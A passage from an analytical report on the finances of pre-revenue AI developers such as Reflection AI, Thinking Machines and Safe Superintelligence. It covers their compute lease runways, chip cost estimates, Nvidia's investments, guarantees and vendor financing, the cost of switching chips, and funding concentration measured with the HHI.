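More than half of that money comes from a round that may not have closed. FutureSearch treats the March round as complete, at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion, but The Straits Times still described it as being in talks in October. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, gave CNBC the $25 billion valuation in April. His public use of the figure suggests that investors had accepted the price, but it doesn't show how much they had paid. Without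 that round, Reflection has raised about $2.1 billion, which would cover the lease for only 14 months.

Reflection also has to pay its staff and Nebius. The table below spreads $1 billion in payments to Nebius evenly to the end of 2029 and assumes that each of Reflection's roughly 230 employees costs $1 million a year. The cost per employee is a guess, but the result isn't very sensitive to it.

| Monthly spending | Runway on $4.63 billion | Runway on $2.13 billion |
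|---|---|---|
| SpaceX lease: $150 million | 31 months (January 2029) | 14 months (September 2027) |
| Lease and Nebius: $174 million | 27 months (September 2028) | 12 months (July 2027) |
| Lease, Nebius and staff: $193 million | 24 months (June 2028) | 11 months (May 2027) |

These are upper limits, because they start on 1 July 2026 and assume that Reflection had spent nothing in its first two years.

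Sales are unlikely to extend Reflection's runway much. FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million a year, or $5 million a month, a thirtieth of the SpaceX rent. Even the top of the forecast range, $380 million a year, would cover about a fifth of the rent. The forecast is one analyst's judgement. It allows for government and corporate agreements that could bring in large sums, but none of them has a published price.

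Reflection can extend its runway by leaving the lease if it gives notice early enough. On the lowest estimate in the table, its cash runs out at the end of May 2027. It would have to give notice by the end of February to pay its bills during the notice period, and it would have no money left when that period ended. To fund another year of work on a smaller budget, the board would need to decide earlier.

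### From rent to chips

Neither Reflection nor SpaceX has said how many chips the $150 million covers. The Google contract offers one way to estimate it, because The Tech Portal gives both the rent and the approximate number of chips:

$920 million ÷ 110,000 chips = $8,364 per chip per month

$8,364 ÷ 730 hours = $11.46 per chip-hour

At that price, Reflection's rent buys 13 million chip-hours a month, equal to about 18,000 chips running continuously.

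Another estimate starts from what it costs to provide a chip. By Jensen Huang's estimate, about $35 billion of the $50 billion to $60 billion that a gigawatt costs to build goes to Nvidia. Suppose the owner recovers that $35 billion over five years, because chips age quickly, and the other $15 billion to $25 billion over fifteen. The yearly payment that recovers a cost over n years with a return of r is:

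yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

To earn a 10 per cent return, the owner needs $9.2 billion a year for the Nvidia equipment and $2.0 billion to $3.3 billion for the rest. Electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.6 billion, bringing the total to roughly $12 billion to $13 billion a year before staff and repairs. Huang has also said that ten gigawatts corresponds to four million to five million chips, or 450,000 per gigawatt at the midpoint. The cost is then about $3.20 per chip-hour, and at that rate Reflection's rent would pay for about 64,000 chips.

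One price is more than three times the other. OpenAI's contract with the cloud company Oracle supports the lower price for large, long-term deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the contract was worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. At the price Google pays, 450,000 chips would cost $45 billion a year, almost as much as building the data centre. SpaceX may have charged Google so much because its chips were available immediately. The rent also covers other equipment, and the chips may differ from those in Huang's figures.

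Reflection rented from the same supplier as Google, in the same month and on similarly short notice, so its price is probably closer to Google's. That makes 18,000 chips the safer assumption, though anyone with access to the contract can check the number. Whatever the number of chips, the amount Mirendil disclosed for pretraining a model, under $10 million, would pay for about two days of Reflection's lease.

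### Who can pay for a gigawatt

The $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab is known to have received would cover about 4 per cent of the cost of building the gigawatt of compute it has agreed to deploy. Nvidia has also invested an undisclosed amount. If the lab's $5 billion round closes, the known total would rise to $7 billion, or 12 to 14 per cent of the cost, and others would have to provide at least $43 billion.

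Several kinds of company can provide the money, often in combination. A landlord can pay for the land, the building and the power connection, which last much longer than the chips. It usually wants a lease of ten years or more and a tenant that will survive the full term. A cloud company can buy the chips as well and rent them out, as SpaceX and Nebius do for Reflection. Lenders can provide most of the purchase price, secured by the equipment and the future rent. The chip maker can invest in the tenant, accept payment over several years or guarantee the rent. It can take more risk than a bank because it also profits from the chips it sells.

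These arrangements spread the construction cost over many years, but Thinking Machines can't yet afford the rent. A full gigawatt would cost $12 billion to $13 billion a year, so the company's $2 billion would last about two months, and $7 billion would last less than seven. Its revenue, at a run rate of about $100 million a year, would have to grow to about 125 times that level to cover the rent, and further to pay its staff.

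Thinking Machines could still make use of the agreement by starting with a small part of the gigawatt and adding more as it raises money or finds customers. Rent on 50 megawatts (a twentieth of a gigawatt) would be about $625 million a year, so $7 billion would cover about 11 years of it. An investor would learn more from the size of the first instalment and the date by which the company must take the rest than from the one-gigawatt total, but neither the size nor the date is public.

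### Who bears the loss if the tenant fails

The owner of a data centre pays most of its costs before collecting any rent. If the tenant fails, the owner's loss depends on how long the tenant had promised to stay and how much the next tenant will pay.

Reflection's exit clause moves most of this risk to SpaceX. If Reflection had a fixed lease to the end of 2029 and collapsed after six months, it would still owe $5.4 billion. SpaceX would probably recover little of that, but it would have a claim on any remaining cash ahead of Reflection's shareholders. Under the actual contract, Reflection can give notice while it still has money and owe nothing after the 90-day notice period. Its investors would keep the remaining cash, and SpaceX would have to find another tenant. SpaceX's public shareholders have borne part of that risk since the company listed on the stock market in June.

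SpaceX can absorb the loss of Reflection, which pays only about 6 per cent of the combined rent from the three contracts, and may even gain if demand is strong. If the market rent for Reflection's chips rose from $150 million to $210 million a month, SpaceX could give notice and earn another $60 million a month from someone else. Reflection could leave and save the same amount by renting elsewhere if the market rent fell to $90 million. Because either side can leave, the price can't stay far from the market rate for much longer than three months unless one of them has other reasons to stay. In practice, the contract is closer to a quarterly rental than to a lease of three and a half years.

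When a cloud company borrows to build a data centre, its lenders can also lose money if the tenant fails. Suppose the data centre costs $5.5 billion, of which the company borrows $4 billion. Its only tenant fails after a year, when the company still owes $3.5 billion, and a buyer offers $3 billion for the site. The cloud company loses the $1.5 billion it invested, apart from any profit it made on the first year's rent, and the lenders lose $0.5 billion. If the chip maker had guaranteed the loan, the chip maker would bear the lenders' $0.5 billion loss.

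The price a buyer would pay is the hardest number to estimate, because developers without revenue all depend on the same investors. If those investors lose confidence, several tenants could leave at once, and many chips would come on the market. An owner that expects to relet at today's price is assuming that its tenant will fail for reasons that don't affect other tenants. That assumption becomes less reasonable as more of the owner's tenants depend on venture capital.

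### Does a company without customers have more for research?

Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025, when Ilya Sutskever argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was closer to its rivals in research compute than the totals suggest. He said that larger developers use much of their compute to serve customers and also need sales staff, engineers and research for product features, all costs that a company with no product avoids.

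Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving customers. If Safe Superintelligence spread its $3 billion over three years, it would spend $1 billion a year. OpenAI's total compute spending was seven times that, and its research spending was five times that. The gap does narrow when only research is counted, as Sutskever said, but most of it remains.

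Accounting for his point about product features could narrow the gap further, because the $5 billion includes work on products. If half of it went on such work, OpenAI's remaining research spending would be 2.5 times as large. But Epoch AI found that most of the $5 billion went on experiments and other research, where Safe Superintelligence hopes to compete, and only a minority on the final training runs of released models.

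The leaders' budgets have since grown. Anthropic's lease with SpaceX alone costs $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. If the reported $5 billion from Nvidia is correct, Safe Superintelligence will have raised $8 billion, or $2.7 billion a year over three years. Anthropic has not said how much of the SpaceX capacity it uses for research. If the share were 71 per cent, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic would spend $10.7 billion a year on research, four times as much as Safe Superintelligence. At 30 per cent, it would spend 1.7 times as much. The two would be equal at 18 per cent, but Anthropic may well have research capacity elsewhere.

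The comparison also leaves out what customers pay. A developer that spends $2 billion serving customers and charges them $4 billion has $2 billion more for research and other costs. Serving customers reduces a research budget only when they pay less than it costs to serve them, or when chips are so scarce that customers and research compete for them. A company without customers can spend its whole compute budget on research, but it has to raise all of that money from investors.

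Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending more on experiments each year than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their compute among many projects, and that showing a new idea works doesn't require the greatest possible scale. He pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current wave of AI, used two graphics chips, and that no experiment behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, used more than 64.

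This reply is stronger than the budget argument because it doesn't require equal spending, but it covers only the discovery of a method. Sutskever accepted in the same interview that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when everyone uses similar methods. A rival with several times the compute could copy a published or leaked idea and use it to train a larger model. Safe Superintelligence's decision in 2026 to increase its compute tenfold suggests that it now expects to need more than a small-scale demonstration.

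According to FutureSearch, Reflection had more compute than any previous developer had for a first open-weight model. That model, Beam, scored 30 on a widely used index of model ability, compared with 46 for the leading open-weight model, and ranked tenth among open-weight models. This is weak evidence about Sutskever's plan, since Reflection uses known methods rather than betting on an undiscovered one, and had its SpaceX chips for less than four months before Beam's release.

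### Common errors

Reflection has $4.6 billion in cash and has committed to spend $7.3 billion on compute. These don't add up to $11.9 billion of resources, because it has to pay for the compute from its cash. If it stayed in both contracts to the end and raised no more money, it would be $2.7 billion short before paying any salaries. A compute commitment adds to a developer's resources only if someone else pays for it, for example when a cloud company gives credit in return for shares.

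Reflection's $6.3 billion is a ceiling rather than a promised amount. Phrases such as "up to" and "over the life of the agreement" usually signal a ceiling. The minimum of "at least one gigawatt" binds Thinking Machines only if the contract sets a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Small differences in dates can also change a ceiling by billions. The Tech Portal says Anthropic's lease runs through 2029, while Quartz says it ends around the middle of that year. The reported total of $45 billion equals 36 months of rent, which fits Quartz's date. Another six months would add $7.5 billion.

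Analysts can overstate a developer's compute by assuming that all the chips arrive on the announced date. Google's reduced fee until October suggests that SpaceX delivered the capacity in stages, and a whole gigawatt will take longer. If Thinking Machines received 100 megawatts at the start of each quarter of 2027, it would have 400 megawatts by the end of the year and an average of 250 over the year. An analyst who assumed it had a gigawatt for all of 2027 would overstate its compute fourfold.

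Research results come even later. FutureSearch had expected Reflection's main model in January 2027, partly because the SpaceX chips came online only in June, and a large training run and the further training after it take more than three months. Beam came out in October, so Reflection probably did much of the work on other chips. Dividing Reflection's rent by its number of models would therefore give a misleading cost per model. When chips arrive late, the developer may save rent, but it still pays its researchers while they wait.

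## Judging how far a developer depends on its chip supplier

A developer depends on its chip supplier if losing that supplier would stop its work. A practical test is to compare how long the developer would need to replace what the supplier provides with how long its cash would last. If it could rent similar chips elsewhere within weeks, it depends very little on the supplier, even if the supplier owns a large share of the developer. But if one firm provides its chips and much of its cash, and its landlord trusts it because of that firm, the developer might not survive a change in the firm's policy.

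In most of these cases the supplier is Nvidia, which is among the main backers of eight of the ten developers in the first section's table. A supplier that lends to, invests in or guarantees the debts of a customer is providing vendor financing. This raises the questions of whether the developer could switch suppliers and whether the supplier's sales are as strong as they look.

### Five ties and where to find them

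| Tie | Where to look | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | Company announcements; the total for private holdings in the supplier's quarterly report; the public register, for a British company | Percentage, price, board seats, vetoes |
| Priority in chip deliveries | Announcements that give a chip model, quantity and date; contracts filed by listed cloud companies | Place in the queue, penalties for late delivery |
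| Joint engineering | Announcements; published code and papers, which often show what chips the software runs on; job advertisements | Who owns the results, whether the work is exclusive |
| Guarantees | The notes to the supplier's quarterly report | Names of smaller beneficiaries |
| Access to unpublished research | Announcements, if the companies choose to mention it | What the supplier saw and how it may use it |

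These ties limit a developer in different ways. A shareholding gives the supplier influence, but it doesn't make another company's chips harder to use. A developer with priority access loses its place in the queue if it leaves, which matters when chips are scarce. Joint engineering makes leaving expensive if the developer fits its software to one maker's hardware. Where the supplier guarantees the developer's rent or debt, the landlord or lender accepted the developer only because of that guarantee, so a developer that loses the supplier could lose its data centre too. Access to the developer's research mainly benefits the supplier, which keeps what it has learned when the relationship ends.

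Announcements often don't distinguish between access to chips and priority in receiving them. "Access" to a new chip may mean only permission to buy it. A delivery date with a quantity is better evidence of priority, and a penalty if the supplier misses that date would be better still.

### Safe Superintelligence: from Google's chips to Nvidia's

In April 2025 Reuters reported that Safe Superintelligence was doing its research mainly on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out through its cloud business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in the start-up, and so had Nvidia. The start-up's main chip supplier was therefore also a shareholder and a competitor in AI research.

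On 27 July 2026 Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence announced a long-term partnership. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports that the start-up would get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, and that the two would work together on Nvidia's current and future platforms, drawing on the start-up's views about where AI is heading. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), the start-up expected Nvidia's investment to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months.

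The announcement documents three of the five ties: a shareholding, joint engineering and access to research. It doesn't mention a guarantee or promise priority in deliveries. The tenfold target suggests that Safe Superintelligence expects to receive many chips within a year, but neither company gave a quantity, and the target doesn't specify a unit. A new chip performs several times as many operations as an older one, so a tenfold rise in operations would take much less than a tenfold rise in chips or electrical power.

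The price of the stake is unconfirmed, because the $5 billion figure Reuters reported still comes from an unnamed source. Dina gives a valuation of $32 billion, but that figure dates from 2025, and nothing shows that Nvidia invested at that valuation. An investment of $5 billion would buy 13.5 per cent of the company at a pre-money valuation of $32 billion, but 4.8 per cent at $100 billion. Any figure for Nvidia's current share of Safe Superintelligence is therefore a guess, and the shares it already held add to the uncertainty.

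The most unusual term of the deal is access to research that the start-up keeps secret. Nvidia says it entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access" to this work. Safe Superintelligence has published nothing, so the fact that a company with Nvidia's technical expertise invested after seeing the research is some evidence that it is promising. The evidence would be stronger if the investor had no chips to sell, because Nvidia earns money when a laboratory decides that its method is ready for more compute. Two people briefed on the deal also told Reuters that it came together within weeks, which left little time to test a research programme.

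### Thinking Machines Lab: a gigawatt of one maker's chips

Thinking Machines' agreement of 10 March 2026 is more specific about hardware. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that its gigawatt would consist of Vera Rubin systems, with the first deployment "targeted for early next year". Because the announcement gives a platform, a quantity and a date, it is better evidence of a place in the supplier's delivery queue than the Safe Superintelligence announcement, although a target does not oblige the supplier to deliver. CNA reported that the start-up would use the chips mainly to train its models.

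Safe Superintelligence is also to contribute ideas to Nvidia's platforms, while Thinking Machines and Nvidia are to design systems for Nvidia's architectures that train models and run them for customers. Software written for those architectures would need more work before it ran well on another maker's chips, so the Thinking Machines agreement probably does more to tie the developer to its supplier.

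Thinking Machines has some alternatives. It also uses Google Cloud, and Nvidia's rival AMD has been a shareholder since 2025. But Google Cloud rents out Nvidia's chips as well as its own, and if Thinking Machines rents Nvidia chips there, it still depends on Nvidia's chips. The rental would still protect it against a late delivery under the March agreement, but would help much less if Nvidia's chips became too expensive or another maker's chips became better.

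The company may depend on Nvidia more for money than for chips. Nvidia invested in the 2025 seed round and again in March, and was reportedly going to supply about half of the next round. If Nvidia withdrew from a $5 billion round, the company would need about $2.5 billion from other investors just after its best-informed investor had left. Finding another chip supplier would be little help if the company couldn't pay for the chips.

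### AMD's purchase of World Labs

World Labs shows how these ties can end in a full takeover. Fei-Fei Li founded the company in 2024 to build models that generate and interpret three-dimensional environments. She is the Stanford professor who led ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that helped start the current wave of AI. Etzioni includes World Labs among his twelve companies without revenue, but it has sold a product, Marble, since late 2025, so it is a borderline case like Thinking Machines.

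AMD announced on 28 September 2026 that it had signed a definitive agreement to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion, paid entirely in AMD shares. The agreement binds both companies, but ITPro's *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (2026) reports that the deal still needs regulatory approval and that they expect to complete it by the end of 2026. World Labs has about 70 specialists, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Bolsters AI Vision With $8.2B Acquisition Of Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs*, so the price is about $117 million per specialist. AMD's market value is roughly $1 trillion, so the new shares would be worth less than 1 per cent of the company.

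Outsiders could see World Labs' ties to AMD growing before the acquisition deal. The companies began adapting World Labs' models to AMD's chips in 2025. In January 2026, Fei-Fei Li said during AMD's CES presentation that part of World Labs' model ran on those chips. AMD invested in World Labs' $1 billion funding round in February. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* notes that Nvidia invested in the same round. Nvidia's stake evidently did not stop World Labs from agreeing to join a rival seven months later. If Nvidia still holds the stake when the deal closes and no special terms apply, it will receive AMD shares in exchange.

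AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, explained the purchase by saying that designing computing platforms requires a deep understanding of how models are changing, while Li said that World Labs' plans needed much more computing infrastructure. As a division of AMD, World Labs could get chips at cost, but it could no longer use competition between chip makers to negotiate better terms, or raise money from outside investors if AMD lost interest in its research.

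### How much of an investment returns to the supplier

The reported $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence can serve as an example. Suppose the developer spends 70 per cent of the money on compute and 60 per cent of that spending reaches Nvidia, either directly or through the cloud company that bought the chips. Suppose also that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its sales left after the cost of making the goods, is 75 per cent:

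gross profit returned = investment × share spent on compute × share reaching the supplier × gross margin

$5 billion × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75 = $1.575 billion

Nvidia pays out $5 billion, receives $2.1 billion in sales and spends $525 million making the chips, a gross margin of 75 per cent. Its net cost is about $3.4 billion for shares priced at $5 billion, a discount of almost a third that no ordinary investor could get. Nvidia's actual gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October 2026, and it forecast 71 to 72 per cent for the next one, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). The forecast margin would reduce Nvidia's profit on the chips to $1.5 billion.

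The share of compute spending that reaches Nvidia matters much more, and it varies with the price the cloud company charges. A gigawatt costs its owner $12 billion to $13 billion a year, according to the estimate in the previous section. The $35 billion of Nvidia equipment inside it, spread over five years, accounts for $7 billion of that, or 54 to 58 per cent, close to the assumed 60 per cent. At the much higher rent Google pays SpaceX, the same gigawatt would bring in about $45 billion a year. Nvidia's equipment would account for only 16 per cent of that rent, and SpaceX would keep most of the rest.

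| How the developer gets its compute | Spent on compute | Reaches Nvidia | Nvidia's gross profit on $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents at the price Google pays SpaceX | 70% | 16% | $0.4 billion |
| Example above | 70% | 60% | $1.6 billion |
| Builds its own data centre for $50 billion per gigawatt | 90% | 70% | $2.4 billion |

Critics call this a circular flow because some of the money the supplier invests comes back to it as sales. Neither entry in the accounts is improper. The concern is that part of the sales growth reflects the supplier's own spending, so investors who extrapolate the growth will overestimate demand from everyone else.

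Pre-revenue developers are too small to create that problem for Nvidia by themselves. The $2.1 billion in the example, which would arrive over several years, is 1.8 per cent of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia sold in one quarter. Nvidia's larger investments are in companies that have customers. By March 2026 it had invested $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, according to CNA's report on the Thinking Machines deal.

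### When the chips would have sold anyway

The calculation assumes that Nvidia would not have made those sales without investing. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's departure, told analysts in November 2026 that demand was "far exceeding supply". If that is right, another customer would have bought the chips at much the same price, so Nvidia's extra profit from Safe Superintelligence's purchases would be close to zero and its stake would cost it the full $5 billion. If a quarter of the sales depended on the investment, the net cost would be $4.6 billion.

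In a shortage, then, Nvidia must be getting something else for its money, possibly early knowledge of what future training methods will need. Chips take years to design, so this knowledge is valuable to a chipmaker, particularly if the laboratory is working on something that larger developers are not. Nvidia's emphasis on research access and joint platform work supports this explanation, and AMD gave much the same reason for buying World Labs.

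Nvidia may also want to keep customers from using rival chips. Safe Superintelligence had used Google's TPUs, and a breakthrough made with them would have been a strong advertisement for those chips. Daniel Newman of the technology research firm The Futurum Group makes a similar argument about neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. He describes them in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* as Nvidia's biggest sustained bet on large customers that won't build competing chips.

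The third explanation is that Nvidia expects the shares to rise. Kress gave this as one of several reasons when she defended the company's investments in August 2026. This motive is hard to separate from the other two because Nvidia doesn't say what it would have paid for a stake without research access or chip sales.

The shortage argument also depends on timing. Thinking Machines' gigawatt is not due to start until 2027, and Nvidia has to order parts long before it sells the chips. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. If demand fell below what those contracts cover, each additional customer would bring Nvidia nearly its full margin on the chips, and perhaps more if Nvidia had already paid for parts it could not otherwise use. Nvidia can therefore invest during a shortage partly to secure later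 buyers. Developers without revenue are unreliable for this purpose, because their investors would probably pull back at the same time as Nvidia's other customers.

### Nvidia's private holdings and guarantees

Nvidia's balance sheet listed $22.3 billion of "non-marketable securities", mainly stakes in private companies, on 25 January 2026 and $43.4 billion on 26 April, according to its quarterly report. By 25 October the amount had reached $65.5 billion, almost three times the January figure. Nvidia also held $44.2 billion of shares in listed companies, making the two holdings combined $109.7 billion.

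The total value of Nvidia's private holdings can't confirm the price of any one stake, because it combines new purchases with changes in the value of older ones. The total grew by $22.2 billion between April and October, which is enough to include $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence. It can still help identify imprecise announcements. CNA described the $30 billion investment in OpenAI as already made in March, yet the total rose by only $21.1 billion between January and April. Nvidia may have been paying in stages, or other companies may have been removed from the total because they listed their shares.

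Guarantees appear separately because the supplier pays nothing unless a customer defaults. Nvidia put its maximum exposure at $118 billion in November, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). Of this, $105 billion relates to one site in Ohio, where SB Energy is to build nine data-centre buildings with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. The guarantee for each building starts when that building is finished, the first in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia says it has so far paid nothing under any of its guarantees.

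The Ohio terms show how a guarantee can tie a developer to one supplier. With some exceptions, the buildings are to hold only Nvidia's equipment for the two decades of the leases, far longer than any chip lasts. OpenAI could still use other chips at other sites.

The other $13 billion consists of various guarantees, and there is no public evidence that any of it supports a developer without revenue. If Thinking Machines wants a landlord to build it a gigawatt of data center capacity, it would naturally ask Nvidia for a guarantee. Readers can look for one in the notes to Nvidia's reports, although a small guarantee might appear only as part of a total.

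Nvidia reports another $32 billion of commitments connected with neoclouds. It offers these companies a deal in which it guarantees a minimum payment (Fortune, 2026). The commitments depend on the partner finding finance and installing the capacity on time, and Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of them if that doesn't happen, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Over the same quarter, its agreements to rent cloud services and data centres for its own research and development rose from $74 billion to $102 billion. To the extent that the landlords have filled those sites with Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's rent can also support its sales.

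### Lucent, Nortel and Nvidia's reply

Critics compare these arrangements with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent new telephone and internet companies money to buy equipment. Lucent, the largest American maker, had committed about $8.1 billion in customer loans and guarantees by September 2000, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Many of the borrowers then failed. Lucent set aside about $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer financing in its 2001 fiscal year and another $1.3 billion in 2002. It lost far more from the fall in orders, as revenue dropped from $21.3 billion to $12.3 billion between those two years.

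By later estimates, its Canadian rival Nortel had extended about $3.1 billion in credit to customers. Nortel lost $27.3 billion in 2001, but much of that came from writing down companies it had bought at the height of the boom, so customer loans explain only a small part of it.

A check limited to shareholdings would miss any influence a chip supplier gains by lending to a developer. Lucent gained such influence over Winstar, a start-up that sold wireless connections to businesses, through a loan that Winstar could not replace. Winstar agreed in 1998 to a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent, and went bankrupt in April 2001 owing more than $700 million. In 2009 a US appeals court held that Lucent, although it did not own Winstar, had controlled it closely enough to count as an insider and had pressed it to buy equipment before it needed any. The court upheld an order for Lucent to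 return $188 million.

Nvidia's guarantees are about as large relative to its sales as Lucent's commitments were. Its maximum exposure of $118 billion is 25 per cent of its annualised revenue, based on the latest quarter. But Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was. Its operating income that quarter was $77.5 billion, so about one and a half quarters of such income would cover the full exposure, most of which lies years ahead. This comparison would be less reassuring in a downturn, because Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees just as its own sales fell, and falling sales caused most of the damage at Lucent.

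Selling shares is also safer for a developer than borrowing, because shares have no repayment date. Safe Superintelligence can't default on Nvidia's $5 billion investment the way Winstar defaulted on its loans, but Nvidia bears more risk than a lender would.

Nvidia has answered the comparison with the telecoms boom more than once. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, first reported by Barron's, it denied relying on vendor financing to increase its sales. It said that customers paid within 53 days on average and that its investments were small beside its revenue. In August 2026 Kress said that Nvidia's risk on its investments in partners was "limited". She said that AI laboratories would provide only about a quarter of the next year's business and that other customers could use the equipment if one partner changed its plans. In November she promised to be "disciplined and selective" in future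 support.

Newer figures weaken parts of this reply. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at the end of July 2026, according to a copy of its quarterly report published by OpenCapital. That is about 60 days of revenue, based on sales of $96.2 billion in the quarter, and a week longer than the figure in the memo. The increase is small, and the timing of deliveries within a quarter could explain it. The growth in investments is harder to dismiss. Nvidia's private holdings rose by $22.2 billion between April and October, about a tenth of its revenue over those six months, although part of the rise may be revaluation. Kress's point about reusing equipment is a good defence of chip sales while demand is strong, but it doesn't apply to Nvidia's shares in a developer, which would lose their value if the developer failed.

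Huang's departure also revealed a dependence on him personally that appears in no filing. He had been central to negotiating Nvidia's investments, and investors worried that the company would cut them back without him. Shares in the neoclouds Nebius and IREN rose by more than 10 per cent when Kress said that support would continue. A developer's chip supply is less secure if it depends on a good relationship with one executive than if it is guaranteed by a contract.

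### Changing chips with and without customers

A developer that switches to another chip maker has to adapt its software first. Programs for Nvidia's chips usually rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, while Google's TPUs and AMD's chips use other software. Common AI frameworks handle many of the differences, but engineers often have to rewrite the small, heavily used routines that determine a training run's speed. They then have to check that a model trained on the new chips learns as well as before, because chips differ in how they round numbers and divide up work. Finally, they tune the system until it is fast enough to justify the cost of renting the chips.

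For a developer without customers, most of the cost of changing chips is lost research time. Suppose Safe Superintelligence was spending $1 billion a year on compute, as the previous section assumed. If a change of chips halved the useful output for three months, it would waste $125 million. Assigning 30 engineers, who each cost $1 million a year, to the change for those three months would add $7.5 million. At the $2.7 billion a year that the company could afford with Nvidia's money, the same disruption would waste about $335 million. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that changing chips is cheapest just before a large expansion, which is when Safe Superintelligence made its agreement.

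A company that runs a service has the same costs and some extra ones. It can't let the service slow down for three months, so it must rent both old and new chips while it tests every model its customers use. It can avoid much of this by keeping the service on the old chips and using the new ones only for research or new models.

A developer with customers can still use chips from more than one maker, as Anthropic does. Anthropic had built its business largely on chips from Google and Amazon when Nvidia (2025) announced that Anthropic would adopt Nvidia's infrastructure "for the first time", starting with one gigawatt. Lilly (2026) reports in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* that Anthropic has since also agreed to use up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips. Its revenue pays for engineers who can keep software running on several kinds of chip, and its orders are large enough to make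 chip makers compete for them. A small laboratory can more easily stop work to switch chips, but it can rarely afford to maintain two versions of its software so that it is always ready to switch.

Safe Superintelligence's agreement with Nvidia is limited evidence that a developer without customers can change chips easily. It shows that such a company can negotiate a move within weeks, but not how much the move costs, because Nvidia provided money along with the chips. A supplier's investment could cover the $125 million in the example many times over. Neither company has said that Safe Superintelligence will stop using Google's chips, but Sutskever called the agreement a "big bet on the Vera Rubin platform", which suggests that most of the new work will run on Nvidia's chips.

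Moving away again would be harder because the company would have a larger system to convert, software adapted to Nvidia's hardware and an important shareholder that would prefer it to stay. If it expected Nvidia to help fund its next expansion, it would also need another source of money. Its position would be stronger if it kept enough of its software working on TPUs to resume research on them within a few months. Any future papers or code could show whether it has.

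## Assessing the effect on competition among AI developers

Large funding rounds could increase competition by paying for challengers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since few newcomers could otherwise afford to train a leading model. But they could also concentrate money, chips and researchers in a few companies that depend on the incumbents' own investors and suppliers, in which case customers would see more developers but little more competition between them.

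Both readings can be right, in different markets. A developer might sell a good, cheap model and still rent its chips from a rival. A competition official therefore has to look separately at how developers compete for capital, compute and researchers, and at how they compete to sell models.

### Capital

Officials often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

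HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and 1,000 when ten firms have equal shares. The 2023 US Merger Guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CB Insights. Over the same period, seven of the ten pre-revenue developers in the first section's table raised a total of $20.2 billion, including the unconfirmed $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence. That total excludes Reflection's unconfirmed round and Nvidia's undisclosed investment in Thinking Machines.

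| | Raised | Share without new firms | Share with new firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $132 billion | 58.1% | 53.4% |
| Anthropic | $95 billion | 41.9% | 38.4% |
| Project Prometheus | $12 billion | – | 4.9% |
| Safe Superintelligence | $5 billion | – | 2.0% |
| Five others | $3.2 billion | – | 1.3% |
| **HHI** | | **5,133** | **4,358** |

The new firms lower the index by 775 points, or 15 per cent. The number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is 10,000 divided by the index, rises from 1.9 to 2.3. Adding $2.5 billion for Reflection would lower the index by less than another 100 points.

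The index depends more on which incumbents the official includes than on the newcomers. Google pays for its AI work largely from its own profits, so it hardly appears in a count of capital raised. If it had spent $95 billion of its own money over the same months, as much as Anthropic raised, counting that spending would lower the index without the newcomers to 3,421. That reduction is more than twice the one from counting all seven newcomers.

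The funding gap may soon widen. In November Anthropic set terms for its stock-market listing, with 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia and Alphabet Just Agreed to Buy $10 Billion Each* (2026). At the midpoint, those shares would sell for $61 billion. Seven firms agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, with Nvidia and Google taking about $10 billion each. FutureSearch's median forecasts for how much six of the newcomers will have raised by the end of 2028 add up to about $42 billion.

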